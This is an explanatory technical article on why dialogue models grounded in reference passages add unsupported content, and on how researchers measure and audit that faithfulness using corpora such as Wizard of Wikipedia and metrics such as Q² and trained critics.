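# Faithfulness of dialogue generators to their grounding knowledge, and why cross-entropy training does not secure it

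## How a grounded dialogue generator works and what counts as a faithful reply

A knowledge-grounded dialogue generator is a language model that receives the conversation so far, along with a text to rely on, and writes the next reply. The text, called the grounding knowledge, may be an encyclopaedia sentence, a section of a manual or a few facts from a database. Customer-service assistants that answer from company documents work this way, as do search assistants that summarise the pages they retrieve. A reply is faithful when the grounding knowledge supports everything the reply asserts, and any unsupported content is called hallucination.

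Developers usually train such a model to imitate replies that people wrote, using a loss called cross-entropy. The resulting models write fluently but also add unsupported content, often even when the input contains the right passage. Much of the research on this problem dates from 2018 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's, but the task and the loss have not changed.

### From a conversation and a passage to a reply

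One training example consists of a conversation history $x$, the grounding knowledge $k$ and a reference response $y$, which is the human-written reply that the model learns to reproduce. The running example comes from the large collection published with *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). In the history $x$, one speaker would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the other speaker surfs. The knowledge $k$ is a single Wikipedia sentence defining surfing as a water sport in which the surfer rides the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The human reply $y$ begins "I absolutely love to surf".

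Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, assume that the right evidence has already been selected, so the generator only has to write the reply. Real systems can fail earlier, by retrieving the wrong page. The assumption is still useful because it means that any unsupported content in the reply comes from the generator.

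The model produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole reply of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the history, the knowledge and the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x, k) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, k)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens that precede position $i$. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of those same probabilities:

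$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, k)$$

With natural logarithms, a reference token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every token of the human reply probability 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

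The prefix $y_{<i}$ in the loss comes from the human reply, a practice called teacher forcing. In the surfing example (treating words as tokens), the model receives "I absolutely love to" and the loss depends on how much probability it gives to "surf". If the model would have opened with "No" on its own, this raises the loss at the first position, but at the second position the model still predicts the word after the human's "I". Teacher forcing lets a developer score every position of a reply in parallel, which makes training efficient. In use there is no human prefix, so the model continues from its own words. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

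Training yields a probability distribution over the next token. Turning distributions into text is the job of a decoding method.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is simple, but it can miss a more probable reply. Suppose the first token could be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.18, even though the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36.

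Beam search reduces this problem by tracking several partial replies at once. At each step it extends all of them, ranks the results by total probability and keeps the best few. With a beam of two, it would find the sequence that starts with B.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, rescales them to sum to 1 and draws one at random. If the candidates are "forward" (0.5), "deep" (0.2), "steep" (0.15) and a tail of less probable tokens, a threshold of 0.6 leaves "forward" and "deep", and "forward" is drawn with probability 5/7. Rashkin and colleagues used this threshold of 0.6, while Dinan and colleagues used beam search with a beam of five. All of these methods choose tokens from the model's probabilities alone, without checking them against $k$.

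### The definition of faithfulness

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, a corrected version of part of *Wizard of Wikipedia*, define the property formally. Let $\mathcal{K}_n$ be the set of facts available at turn $n$, and let $u_n$ be the utterance at that turn (the $k$ and $y$ of the notation above). The utterance is faithful if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K}_n, \quad \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset, \quad \Gamma_n \vDash u_n$$

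The symbol $\vDash$ denotes semantic consequence, or entailment. The condition is that some non-empty selection of the facts entails the utterance, meaning that the utterance is true on every interpretation that makes all the selected facts true. One fact may be enough, but the selection must entail the whole utterance, so a single unsupported clause makes an otherwise sound reply unfaithful. This is usually called partial hallucination.

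Under this condition only the knowledge counts as support, so a claim that merely repeats what the user said earlier is unsupported unless the knowledge contains it too. The conversation history is still needed to work out what a reply means. In another *Wizard of Wikipedia* exchange, one speaker asks whether armadillos are native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world, and the other answers that yes, they are most commonly found in North, Central and South America. Without the question, a reader can't tell what "they" refers to. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) handles such cases by first defining support for a stand-alone proposition and then extending the definition to utterances in context through their explicatures. An explicature is roughly the full proposition that an utterance conveys once the context has filled its gaps. Filling those gaps can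 show that a reply has less support than it seemed to have. Here, "they" means armadillos in general, but the Wikipedia sentence with that range describes only the nine-banded armadillo.

Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is agreement with the real world. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) counts unsupported content as hallucination "even if it is true in the real world". In one example, about the film *The Social Network*, the passage covers Mark Zuckerberg's student website and the classmates who approached him afterwards. The human reply adds that Justin Timberlake is in the film, which is true but not supported by the passage.

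Conversely, a reply can be faithful to its document but false. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) reproduces a conversation about the film *Inception* in which the worker holding the document tells the other that the film came out in 2009. The document gives that year, but the film reached cinemas in 2010. Even a perfectly faithful generator is therefore only as reliable as its sources, which someone else has to check.

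### How replies depart from the knowledge

A hallucination is called intrinsic if it contradicts the grounding knowledge and extrinsic if the knowledge neither confirms nor refutes it. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with one reply about the film *X-Men 2*. The grounding knowledge is a set of triples (subject, relation, object), one of which names Bryan Singer as the director. The reply names Patrick Stewart instead, which is an intrinsic hallucination, and adds "in 2004", which is extrinsic because nothing in the input confirms or refutes it. Ji and colleagues check for both kinds against the dialogue history as well as the knowledge, a broader basis than the FaithDial definition allows. A contradiction is an error if the source is right, but an unverifiable addition might be true, and a reader who has only the passage cannot tell.

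Invented personal experience is formally a kind of unverifiable addition, but it deserves separate treatment because retrieving a better passage cannot fix it. Encyclopaedias contain no information about a language model's personal experience. Rashkin and colleagues give "I love dogs, too!" as an example of what an informative agent must not produce. Such a sentence may well be true of the crowdworker who writes it, but it is false of a model that reproduces it.

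In the surfing reply, the worker professes to love surfing, calls riding on the forward face of a moving wave exhilarating, and asks whether there are many sharks nearby. The detail about the wave's forward face comes from the knowledge, but the love of surfing and the exhilaration do not. The closing question asserts nothing, so it needs no support. The FaithDial annotators therefore labelled the reply a partial hallucination.

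In their replacement, the wizard says it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, and sympathises about the sharks. It then restates the passage, saying that a surfer can ride either the forward or the deep face of a wave, which typically brings the rider close to the shore. This reply counts as faithful even though no sentence about wave riding entails that the speaker is a bot, because the working standard is a little looser than the formula. The FaithDial rules require the wizard to admit ignorance when the knowledge lacks an answer, and they call for empathy when the user reports something very unfortunate, so they allow honest remarks about the bot itself and ordinary courtesy.

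In the next turn of the original conversation, one invention leads to another. After hearing that the partner surfs, the user asks where. The worker describes a hidden cove nearby and adds that good waves are found primarily in the Pacific. According to the knowledge for that turn, they are found primarily in the ocean, with lakes and rivers as alternatives. The word "Pacific" therefore makes the factual half of the reply unsupported too.

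A reply can also be faithful but useless. In their study of the origin of hallucinations, Dziri and colleagues describe a user who cannot find a job, is thinking of going back to school to become a counsellor, and asks what the other speaker does for a living. The reply explains that marketing is used to create and retain customers, which the knowledge fully supports but which does not answer the question. They call such a reply uncooperative, and they label remarks like "Sounds good", which convey no factual information, generic. Faithfulness is therefore necessary for a good reply but not sufficient. Rashkin and colleagues build this into their task by requiring replies that suit the conversation, which often means restating the evidence in new words (abstractive) rather than copying it (extractive).

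### Three corpora of human conversations

Most of the evidence comes from three English-language corpora, all written by paid crowdworkers. They include CMU-DoG, Zhou and colleagues' collection of conversations about films, and TopicalChat, which Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues collected at Amazon and described in *Topical-Chat* (2023), a paper first presented in 2019. The knowledge lengths in the table are averages from Dziri and colleagues' study of the three corpora.

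| Corpus | Conversations | Average turns | Who saw the knowledge | Average knowledge length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 22,311 | 9 | The wizard only | 27 words |
| CMU-DoG | 4,112 | 21 | One worker in 2,128 conversations, both in 1,984 | 215 words |
| TopicalChat | about 11,000 | 22 | Both, with identical or partly different texts | 300 words |

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, one worker played a curious apprentice and the other a knowledgeable wizard. Before each reply, a search system showed the wizard Wikipedia paragraphs containing about 61 candidate sentences. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the intended reply or chose "no sentence used", which happened 6.2% of the time. The apprentice saw neither the paragraphs nor the wizard's choice. Dinan and colleagues told wizards not to parrot the text and to make it fun and engaging if possible, and observed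 that both speakers mixed facts with personal feelings.

CMU-DoG covers 30 films. Each document has four sections, one with basic information and three about the plot. The next section appeared after a few exchanges. When only one worker had the document, that worker had to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film, and the instructions barred personal knowledge that was not in the document. When both workers had it, they had to discuss the content and show whether they liked the film.

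Whether a reply counts as faithful can depend on whether it is judged against the current section or the whole document. The worker who dated *Inception* to 2009 did so after the first plot section had appeared, but the year is in the section before it, so the remark is faithful to the document even though the current section does not support it. *A Compare Aggregate Transformer for Understanding Document-grounded Dialogue* (2020) notes that the conversations are not limited to the section on display, and it uses the full document, around 800 words, as the knowledge.

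TopicalChat has no assigned roles. Both workers received reading sets built from Washington Post articles, the opening sections of Wikipedia entries and "fun facts" from Reddit. In some conversations the two sets were identical, and in others they differed in the fun facts or in the detail of the Wikipedia text. After each message, the worker marked which section it drew on, with "Personal Knowledge" as one of the options. Because the workers did not mark individual sentences, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave the model the sentence whose wording was closest to the human reference response. The grounding knowledge in their experiments is therefore a guess made after the fact, and it depends on a human response that a deployed system would not have.

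### Whether opinions and small talk should count

People chatting about surfing or films have opinions. The instructions for CMU-DoG explicitly asked for them in nearly half of the conversations, and TopicalChat gave workers a box to tick for personal knowledge. Calling such content hallucination judges it by a purpose its writers did not have, and some researchers think this standard is too blunt. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing metrics for treating unverifiable content as error. Its method splits each turn into small claims, checks them against trusted sources and the dialogue history, and sorts the unverifiable ones into subjective, contradicted, lacking evidence and abstaining. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support agents, goes further in its own setting by exempting pure emotional support and generic coping suggestions. Its checker first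 determines whether a reply contains advice or facts that rest on concrete details of the user's situation.

The case for the strict reading is that models can learn unsupported content from these conversations. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) argues that systems trained to mimic human dialogue can replicate its unattributable content and perhaps amplify it, and it cites healthcare and education as settings where invented information matters. A patient asking about a drug, for example, gains nothing from an assistant's invented experience of taking it. Rashkin and colleagues base the standard on a system's purpose. They allow a system meant to be engaging to chat, but require one meant to be informative to share only verifiable information and leave out subjective remarks and invented traits. FaithDial bases the standard on the speaker's role. The human seeker may voice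 opinions and introduce new facts, while the bot must keep to the knowledge and may express an opinion only if the source supports it.

For an information-seeking system, the strict reading seems right. It still allows questions, sympathy and admissions of ignorance, so it rules out less than its critics fear. The lenient reading suits companionship and support, though an exemption for comforting words does not obviously cover a machine's account of its favourite cove. The strict reading does make measurements harder to interpret, because it counts both a worker's enthusiasm for a film and a wrong date as hallucinations. Audits of these corpora classed "more than 60%" of replies as hallucinated, and that figure needs a breakdown by type before anyone can say how much harm it represents.

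## Measuring whether a reply is supported by its knowledge

Any such percentage depends on how the researchers decided which replies were unsupported. Checking each reply against its passage by hand is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use automatic measures, which range from counting the words the reply and passage share to prompting a large language model to judge the reply.

These measures often disagree, for example on the two versions of the surfing reply. A sound measure should score the FaithDial replacement, which states that the bot cannot surf, above the original, which contains a made-up claim that the bot loves surfing.

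### Why similarity to the reference response is the wrong test

The most familiar measures for generated text compare a model with the human-written reference response and do not check its reply against the knowledge. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, $e^{\mathcal{L}_{CE}}$, and measures how well the model predicts the reference. BLEU measures how closely the model's own output matches the reference. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short outputs.

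If the reference reply is unsupported, BLEU and perplexity both improve when a model reproduces the unsupported content. With the original surfing reply as the reference, a model that repeats the invented love of surfing word for word gets a perfect BLEU score. The faithful replacement shares no four-word sequence with that reference, so its BLEU score without smoothing is zero. Perplexity likewise improves as the model assigns more probability to "love" after "I absolutely". For this reason, Dziri and colleagues left out comparisons with the human replies when they tested models on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

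Faithful references would solve only part of the problem, because a good paraphrase can still differ from the reference in wording. In their survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) collect results from news summarisation in which BLEU had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings of faithfulness, and three versions of ROUGE, a similar overlap measure, had correlations between 0.12 and 0.14. A conversation usually allows more acceptable replies than an article allows summaries, so there is little reason to expect these measures to do better in dialogue.

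### Word overlap with the knowledge

The cheapest relevant measures compare the reply with the knowledge instead. Lexical precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the knowledge. Token F1 combines it with recall, the share of the knowledge's words that occur in the reply. If the reply has $|y|$ words, the knowledge has $|k|$ words and $m$ of them match, then

$$P = \frac{m}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|k|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|y|+|k|}$$

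The surfing passage has 36 words. The original reply has 26, of which 11 match the passage, counting a repeated word at most as many times as it appears there. Its precision is therefore 0.42 and its F1 is 0.35. The faithful replacement has 51 words and 16 matches, for a precision of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.37. Precision ranks the two replies in the wrong order, and F1 barely separates them. The faithful reply has lower precision because its apology and admission need words that are not in the passage, while the original reply combines its invented enthusiasm with a copied phrase about the face of a moving wave.

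Overlap also doesn't measure how words combine. Rashkin and colleagues point out that dropping "not" can leave lexical precision high while changing the meaning completely. Suppose the knowledge is "This wave is not safe for beginners" and the reply is "This wave is safe for beginners". Every word of the reply is in the knowledge, so precision is 1, and F1 is 0.92, although the reply means the opposite.

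Real systems make similar errors. In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) labelled replies from two models trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Nine of the ten words in one reply match its grounding passage, but the reply has French cuisine influencing Italian cuisine, whereas in the passage Italian cuisine influenced French.

On average, token overlap does carry some information about consistency. For dodecaDialogue, one of the two models, it averaged 0.426 on replies consistent with the knowledge and 0.299 on inconsistent ones. BERTScore, which compares learned vector representations of the words, did worse. It averaged 0.179 on the inconsistent replies, higher than the 0.164 it averaged on a random sample from the same model. Lexical precision is still useful for estimating how much of a reply is copied.

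### Entailment models

Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, a natural language inference (NLI) model estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither, which is labelled neutral. To measure faithfulness, a developer uses the knowledge as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. Rashkin and colleagues used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on MNLI, a general collection of labelled sentence pairs. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels because the knowledge does not support the reply in either case. Unlike overlap measures, such a model can in principle detect a missing "not" or a reversed influence.

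Most NLI models learned from pairs of single sentences, while grounding knowledge may run to many paragraphs. One workaround, which Li and colleagues describe for summarisation, compares every sentence $r_j$ of the output with every sentence $s_i$ of the source:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_i \; N(s_i, r_j)$$

Here $J$ is the number of output sentences and $N$ is the model's entailment score. Each output sentence receives its highest entailment score against any single source sentence, and the final score is the average of these. Off-the-shelf NLI models performed poorly with this method. The formula can also miss support for an output sentence that combines facts from two source sentences, because neither may entail it alone.

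An accurate NLI model would find that the passage does not entail the original surfing reply. It would also reject the replacement, because the passage does not entail the bot's remarks about itself. Even the replacement's sentence-by-sentence score could reach at most about 0.25, because only the last of its four sentences restates the passage.

Such false alarms are common in dialogue. When Honovich and colleagues applied an NLI model to whole replies, it recognised only 46.8% of the consistent ones, partly because they counted every neutral prediction as inconsistent. Its overall accuracy was 65.3% on a set split equally between consistent and inconsistent replies.

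### Checking a reply by asking questions

Q², the measure that gives Honovich and colleagues' paper its title, replaces the single verdict with a series of small checks:

1. A language-processing tool marks the named entities and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each marked phrase, a question-generation model writes questions that the phrase should answer. From "coffee is very acidic", for example, it takes "coffee" and writes "What is very acidic?"
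3. A question-answering model tries each question on the reply itself. If it does not recover the original phrase, the program discards the question. The program also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, and questions containing "my" or "your", because they usually concern opinions or personal matters.
4. The question-answering model answers the best remaining question for each phrase from the knowledge, or reports that the knowledge contains no answer.
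5. The program compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. In other cases an NLI model compares them, with the question attached for context: entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral verdict falls back on the F1 between the answers.
6. The reply's score is the average over its questions. If no question survives, the program uses the NLI model's verdict on the whole reply.

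The NLI comparison in step 5 lets "LA" match "Los Angeles". With a threshold of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the labelled replies correctly, against 73.1% when it compared answers by word overlap alone. It caught 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also flagged nearly a third of the consistent ones. The annotators skipped consistent replies that were pure small talk, which made the test set more favourable to Q².

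For the surfing example, the filter in step 3 matters most. It removes questions about what "I" love, so the invented hobby is not scored, but it keeps a question about the forward face of the wave, which the passage answers. The filter also removes the replacement's remarks about being a bot. Q² thus avoids the false alarm that an NLI model produces, but it also misses the invented hobby.

Dziri and colleagues suspect a wider weakness in detecting partial hallucinations. They trained T5, a general-purpose language model, on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and separately on FaithDial. The Q² scores differed little, at 75.2 for the *Wizard of Wikipedia* version and 79.5 for the FaithDial version. But a classifier they had trained to detect hallucination flagged 46.5% of the first version's replies and only 4.3% of the second's.

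### Trained critics

That classifier is a critic, a model trained to separate supported replies from unsupported ones. Its training set, FaithCritic, is a by-product of the FaithDial corrections. It contains about 14,000 *Wizard of Wikipedia* replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated and about 20,000 faithful replies, which are either originals that the knowledge supported or newly edited replacements. The critic is a RoBERTa model that takes the knowledge and the reply as input and classifies the reply as supported or unsupported. After this training, it should reject the original surfing reply and accept the replacement.

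Dziri and colleagues tested how well this training transfers to BEGIN, the benchmark that *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* introduced. BEGIN contains 12,288 human-labelled replies from four models, each trained on the three corpora in turn. The FaithCritic model scored 71.6% without any training on BEGIN, against 61.1% for the same architecture trained on MNLI. Training on two collections built to teach consistency in dialogue gave 59.8% and 58.8%. On FaithCritic's own test data, the advantage over MNLI training was smaller, at 86.5% against 81.6%.

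Annotators judged about 70% of BEGIN replies unattributable, so a program that flagged every reply would reach an accuracy of 70% or more on them. Dziri and colleagues call the scores accuracies in their results but describe the gain as an improvement in F1 in their abstract, so it is hard to know how far the critic's 71.6% is above this baseline.

The critic may also have learned to classify replies partly by their style, without comparing them with the knowledge. All of its negative examples are original crowdworker replies, while many of its positive examples are edited replies written in the voice of a bot. Reliance on style could help explain why human raters found far more hallucination than the critic did in replies from models trained on FaithDial.

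*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* used the BEGIN benchmark to test eight metrics, including overlap, vector similarity, Q² and NLI classifiers, and found that all of them relied heavily on spurious correlations. They tended to misjudge faithful replies worded differently from the source and unsupported replies that reused many of its words. They also gave their lowest scores to replies based on long source texts.

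### Language-model judges

Since then, developers have increasingly used language models as judges. A common design splits the reply into claims and checks each one against the knowledge. The score is the fraction of claims the judge finds supported, so a reply with one invented detail among five claims gets 0.8 instead of simply failing.

How the reply is split can change the score. The original surfing reply could yield three claims: that the speaker loves surfing, that surfers ride the forward face of a moving wave, and that doing so is exhilarating. Only the second is supported, so the reply scores 0.33. If the splitter combines the second and third claims, neither of the two resulting claims is supported and the score is 0. The replacement makes two claims about the bot and two about waves, so it scores 0.5 unless the instructions exempt honest remarks about the speaker. Here the replacement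 correctly scores higher than the original, but it still gets only half the full score despite being faithful.

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe an assistant that uses a research group's own papers to answer questions. Its claim-level judge is MiniCheck, a model with under a billion parameters that decides whether a paragraph contains a given statement. They first compared MiniCheck's judgements with human annotations in RAGTruth, a corpus of machine-written responses with hallucinated passages marked. On question answering its AUROC was 0.950, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen supported response above a hallucinated one 95% of the time. On the corpus's other two tasks, summarising and turning data into text, its AUROC was only 0.708 and 0.723. The validation used only 120 responses, and none of the three tasks is open-ended conversation.

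MiniCheck compares each claim with one passage at a time, so it marks a claim as unsupported if the support is split between two passages. If one passage gives a loan's interest rate and another the date from which it applies, a sentence combining the two is faithful under the formal definition, which allows any combination of facts to support a claim. Fischer and colleagues therefore call their scores a lower bound, and suggest that most claims marked unsupported are syntheses of several passages. They cite the fact that the system invented no citations to papers in its collection, but this does not show that each claim has support. The scores are a lower bound only if MiniCheck never marks an unsupported claim as supported. Giving it all the passages together would allow joint support, but would also lengthen the knowledge, and the older metrics performed poorly on long knowledge.

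A more basic error in the same project was that an early version of the logs left out passages the assistant had read, so the judge could not credit claims based on them. This made the assistant seem no better grounded than a simpler system that received five retrieved documents. Three independent runs on two models all gave this null result because they shared the same fault. With complete logs, the share of supported claims on those models was 0.54 and 0.63 for the assistant, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for the simpler system.

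*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence for multi-turn conversation. It tests hallucination detectors on Korean financial dialogues. GPT-4o played both the customer and the assistant in conversations of four to eight turns, based on real financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted hallucinations through small edits, such as a changed number or a misused financial term, and human annotators reviewed the results. Half of the 808 test samples contain a hallucination. Each detector received the conversation, the retrieved passages and the reply, and gave a single verdict. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flagged.

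| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.864 | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.859 | 0.912 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5 | 0.833 | 0.877 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.775 | 0.905 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o | 0.715 | 0.691 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.958 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The best of them are useful, but testing them on an even split of faithful and hallucinated replies makes their precision look higher than it would be where hallucinations are rarer. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of faithful replies. With the same error rates on 1,000 replies, 50 of them hallucinated, it would catch about 42 hallucinations and raise about 105 false alarms, so fewer than three in ten of its alarms would be right. A hallucination rate of 5% is realistic. When GPT-4o and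 Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the benchmark's questions freely, Cho and colleagues found contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant content in 3.5% and 5.2% of replies, using another language model as the judge. They estimated a much higher rate, 21.9%, for a deployed financial chatbot, counting needless refusals as hallucinations too. At that rate, about two in three alarms would be right.

Refusals were the hardest replies to classify. In a second test, the detectors also had to say whether a refusal was justified, and GPT-5 classified only 62.5% of refusals correctly. The commercial models could recognise needless refusals but often marked justified ones as faults. Using such a model as a judge would penalise a faithful system for abstaining when the knowledge contains no answer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on similar data with written reasons raised its accuracy on refusals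 to 75% and its overall accuracy to 89.6%, above GPT-5's 85.5%. Largely the same pipeline produced the training and test errors, so some of the gain may not carry over to natural mistakes.

All of these scores measure how well a detector recovers inserted errors. Cho and colleagues compared a language-model judge with people only on a smaller task, checking the quality of the benchmark. The judge agreed with people 77% of the time on whether an inserted error was of the intended type, while people agreed with each other 85% of the time. The figures were 97% and 96% on whether answers in the clean dialogues were correct. Each comparison used 40 sampled items.

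### Human annotation

Researchers test all the other measures against human labels, which depend on the instructions annotators receive. BEGIN uses three categories. A reply is fully attributable if the knowledge supports all of its information, not attributable if any of it lacks support, and generic if it is too vague to convey new information, as with "I don't know about that". BEGIN first tried to divide the unattributable replies into unsupported additions, contradictions and off-topic remarks, but annotators could not draw the boundaries reliably. The FaithDial annotators used five classes, separating full from partial hallucination and cooperative from uncooperative faithful replies, so percentages from the two projects are not directly comparable.

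*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* introduced the AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) protocol, which has two stages. Annotators first set aside replies that are too vague or garbled to interpret, then judge whether the source supports the rest. Without the first stage, they would have to guess what an unclear reply means, and might guess differently. The BEGIN team skipped the first stage because annotators in the AIS study had found more than 90% of conversational replies interpretable. Dziri and colleagues kept both stages when they evaluated FaithDial-trained models, and also asked annotators to rate the faithful replies for cooperativeness, engagement and use of new wording.

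Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Material | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN replies | Three categories | alpha 0.7 |
| 500 replies from the FaithDial project | Five response classes | kappa 0.75 |
| 100 replies from the Q² test set | Consistent or inconsistent | kappa 0.853 |
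| Summaries, in a study that Li and colleagues cite | Faithful or unfaithful | kappa 0.58 |
| The same summaries | Type of error | kappa 0.39 |

The highest figure comes from three of the Q² paper's authors, who had chosen clear and coherent examples. BEGIN dropped replies on which all three annotators chose different categories, so its final labels leave out some of the hardest cases. Broad labels are fairly reliable in dialogue, but the low figure for error types is a reason not to base a detailed breakdown on a few annotators' judgements.

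The next table compares the two surfing replies. The overlap scores come from a direct count, and the other automatic results follow from each measure's rules.

| Measure | Original reply | FaithDial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical precision | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Token F1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| NLI on the whole reply | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Q² | Wave detail matches, love of surfing ignored | Wave details match, bot remarks ignored |
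| FaithCritic-trained critic | Unsupported | Supported |
| Claim-level judge | 0 to 0.33 | 0.5 |
| FaithDial rules | Partial hallucination | Faithful |

Much of the disagreement concerns remarks about the speaker, which could lead a strict reader of the BEGIN categories to reject even the replacement.

### Choosing and validating a measure

No measure is reliable enough to use on a new system without checking it first. A developer could proceed as follows.

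1. Write the rules for support before choosing a measure. They should settle whether the knowledge is the current passage or the whole document, whether earlier turns count, and how to treat opinions, sympathy, remarks about the bot and admissions of ignorance.
2. Collect replies from the system itself. At a hallucination rate of 5%, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten hallucinated replies, too few to estimate recall. Add replies that look suspicious or on which cheap measures disagree, and use only the random part to estimate the overall rate.
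3. Have three people label each reply, judging interpretability first and support second, and calculate their agreement. If it is low, revise the rules and label again, since no measure can reliably match labels on which people themselves differ.
4. Run the candidate measures on the labelled replies, along with word overlap and a rule that flags everything. Set any threshold on one half of the data and test it on the other. Report precision and recall for unsupported replies, with precision recalculated for the rate expected in use.
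5. Break the results down by the known weak points: paraphrases, copied wording, long passages, claims that need two passages, and refusals.
6. Test the whole pipeline with cases whose answer is certain. A sentence copied from the knowledge should pass. The same sentence should fail after someone removes a "not" or swaps in the knowledge from another conversation. Confirm as well that the judge receives everything the generator received.
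7. Choose the cheapest measure that passes, and keep it out of the system's training. Rashkin and colleagues relied more on human ratings for this reason, because they had used their automatic measures to steer the model, and the same caution applies to judges used as training rewards. Repeat the validation whenever the generator, the subject matter or the language changes.

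## What audits found in the training conversations and in model replies

Automatic measures miss too much to establish how much of a training corpus is unsupported, so the best evidence comes from people who read the replies next to their passages. In 2022, Dziri and colleagues had annotators label crowdworkers' replies from the three corpora, then replies from models trained on those corpora. They concluded that more than 60% of the human replies were hallucinated and that the models hallucinated even more. Later counts support the conclusion about human replies, but the conclusion about models holds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and not for every model tested.

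### How the audit worked

Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each corpus. They first discussed the task at length with the researchers and wrote justifications for 50 practice ratings. Each reply received one of five labels: faithful, uncooperative (supported but unfit for the conversation), generic, partly hallucinated or fully hallucinated. Only the knowledge for the current turn counted as support. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the researchers left out replies for which the wizard had selected no sentence, so these do not inflate the results.

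Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more training replies, all from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, because its short passages made the work faster. They had passed a 14-question test and a pilot round with individual feedback. For each reply, they first judged whether it contained any facts, opinions or feelings that the evidence did not support. If it did, they chose the type of unsupported content and recorded whether the reply also contained anything supported. They judged whether a reply was generic or uncooperative only if it had no unsupported content.

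The linguists agreed closely on the five labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on TopicalChat. Crowdworkers reached 0.75 on a set of 500 replies that three of them judged. This level of agreement makes the overall findings trustworthy, though one group may still have judged more strictly than the other.

### How much of the human conversation was unsupported

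The linguists' labels, as percentages of replies, were as follows.

| Corpus | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total hallucinated | Faithful | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| TopicalChat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

The totals are similar, but the kind of hallucination differs. A typical hallucinated reply in *Wizard of Wikipedia* mixes information from the passage with information that isn't in it. In CMU-DoG, most hallucinated replies contain nothing that the passage supports. In every corpus, fewer than a quarter of the replies were both supported by the passage and suited to the conversation.

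There are several estimates for *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and they do not match.

| Judge | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two linguists | 200 | 62.0% hallucinated |
| Crowdworkers in the audit | 4,000 | 74.4% hallucinated |
| Crowdworkers for FaithDial | About 25,000 | 71.4% hallucinated |
| NLI model | 73,571 | 77% not entailed |

Sampling error explains only part of the spread. The standard error of a percentage is

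$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of replies. It is 3.4 percentage points for the linguists' sample and 0.7 for the 4,000 replies. The gap of 12.4 points between the two estimates is about 3.5 times the standard error of their difference, so the choice of replies is unlikely to account for all of it.

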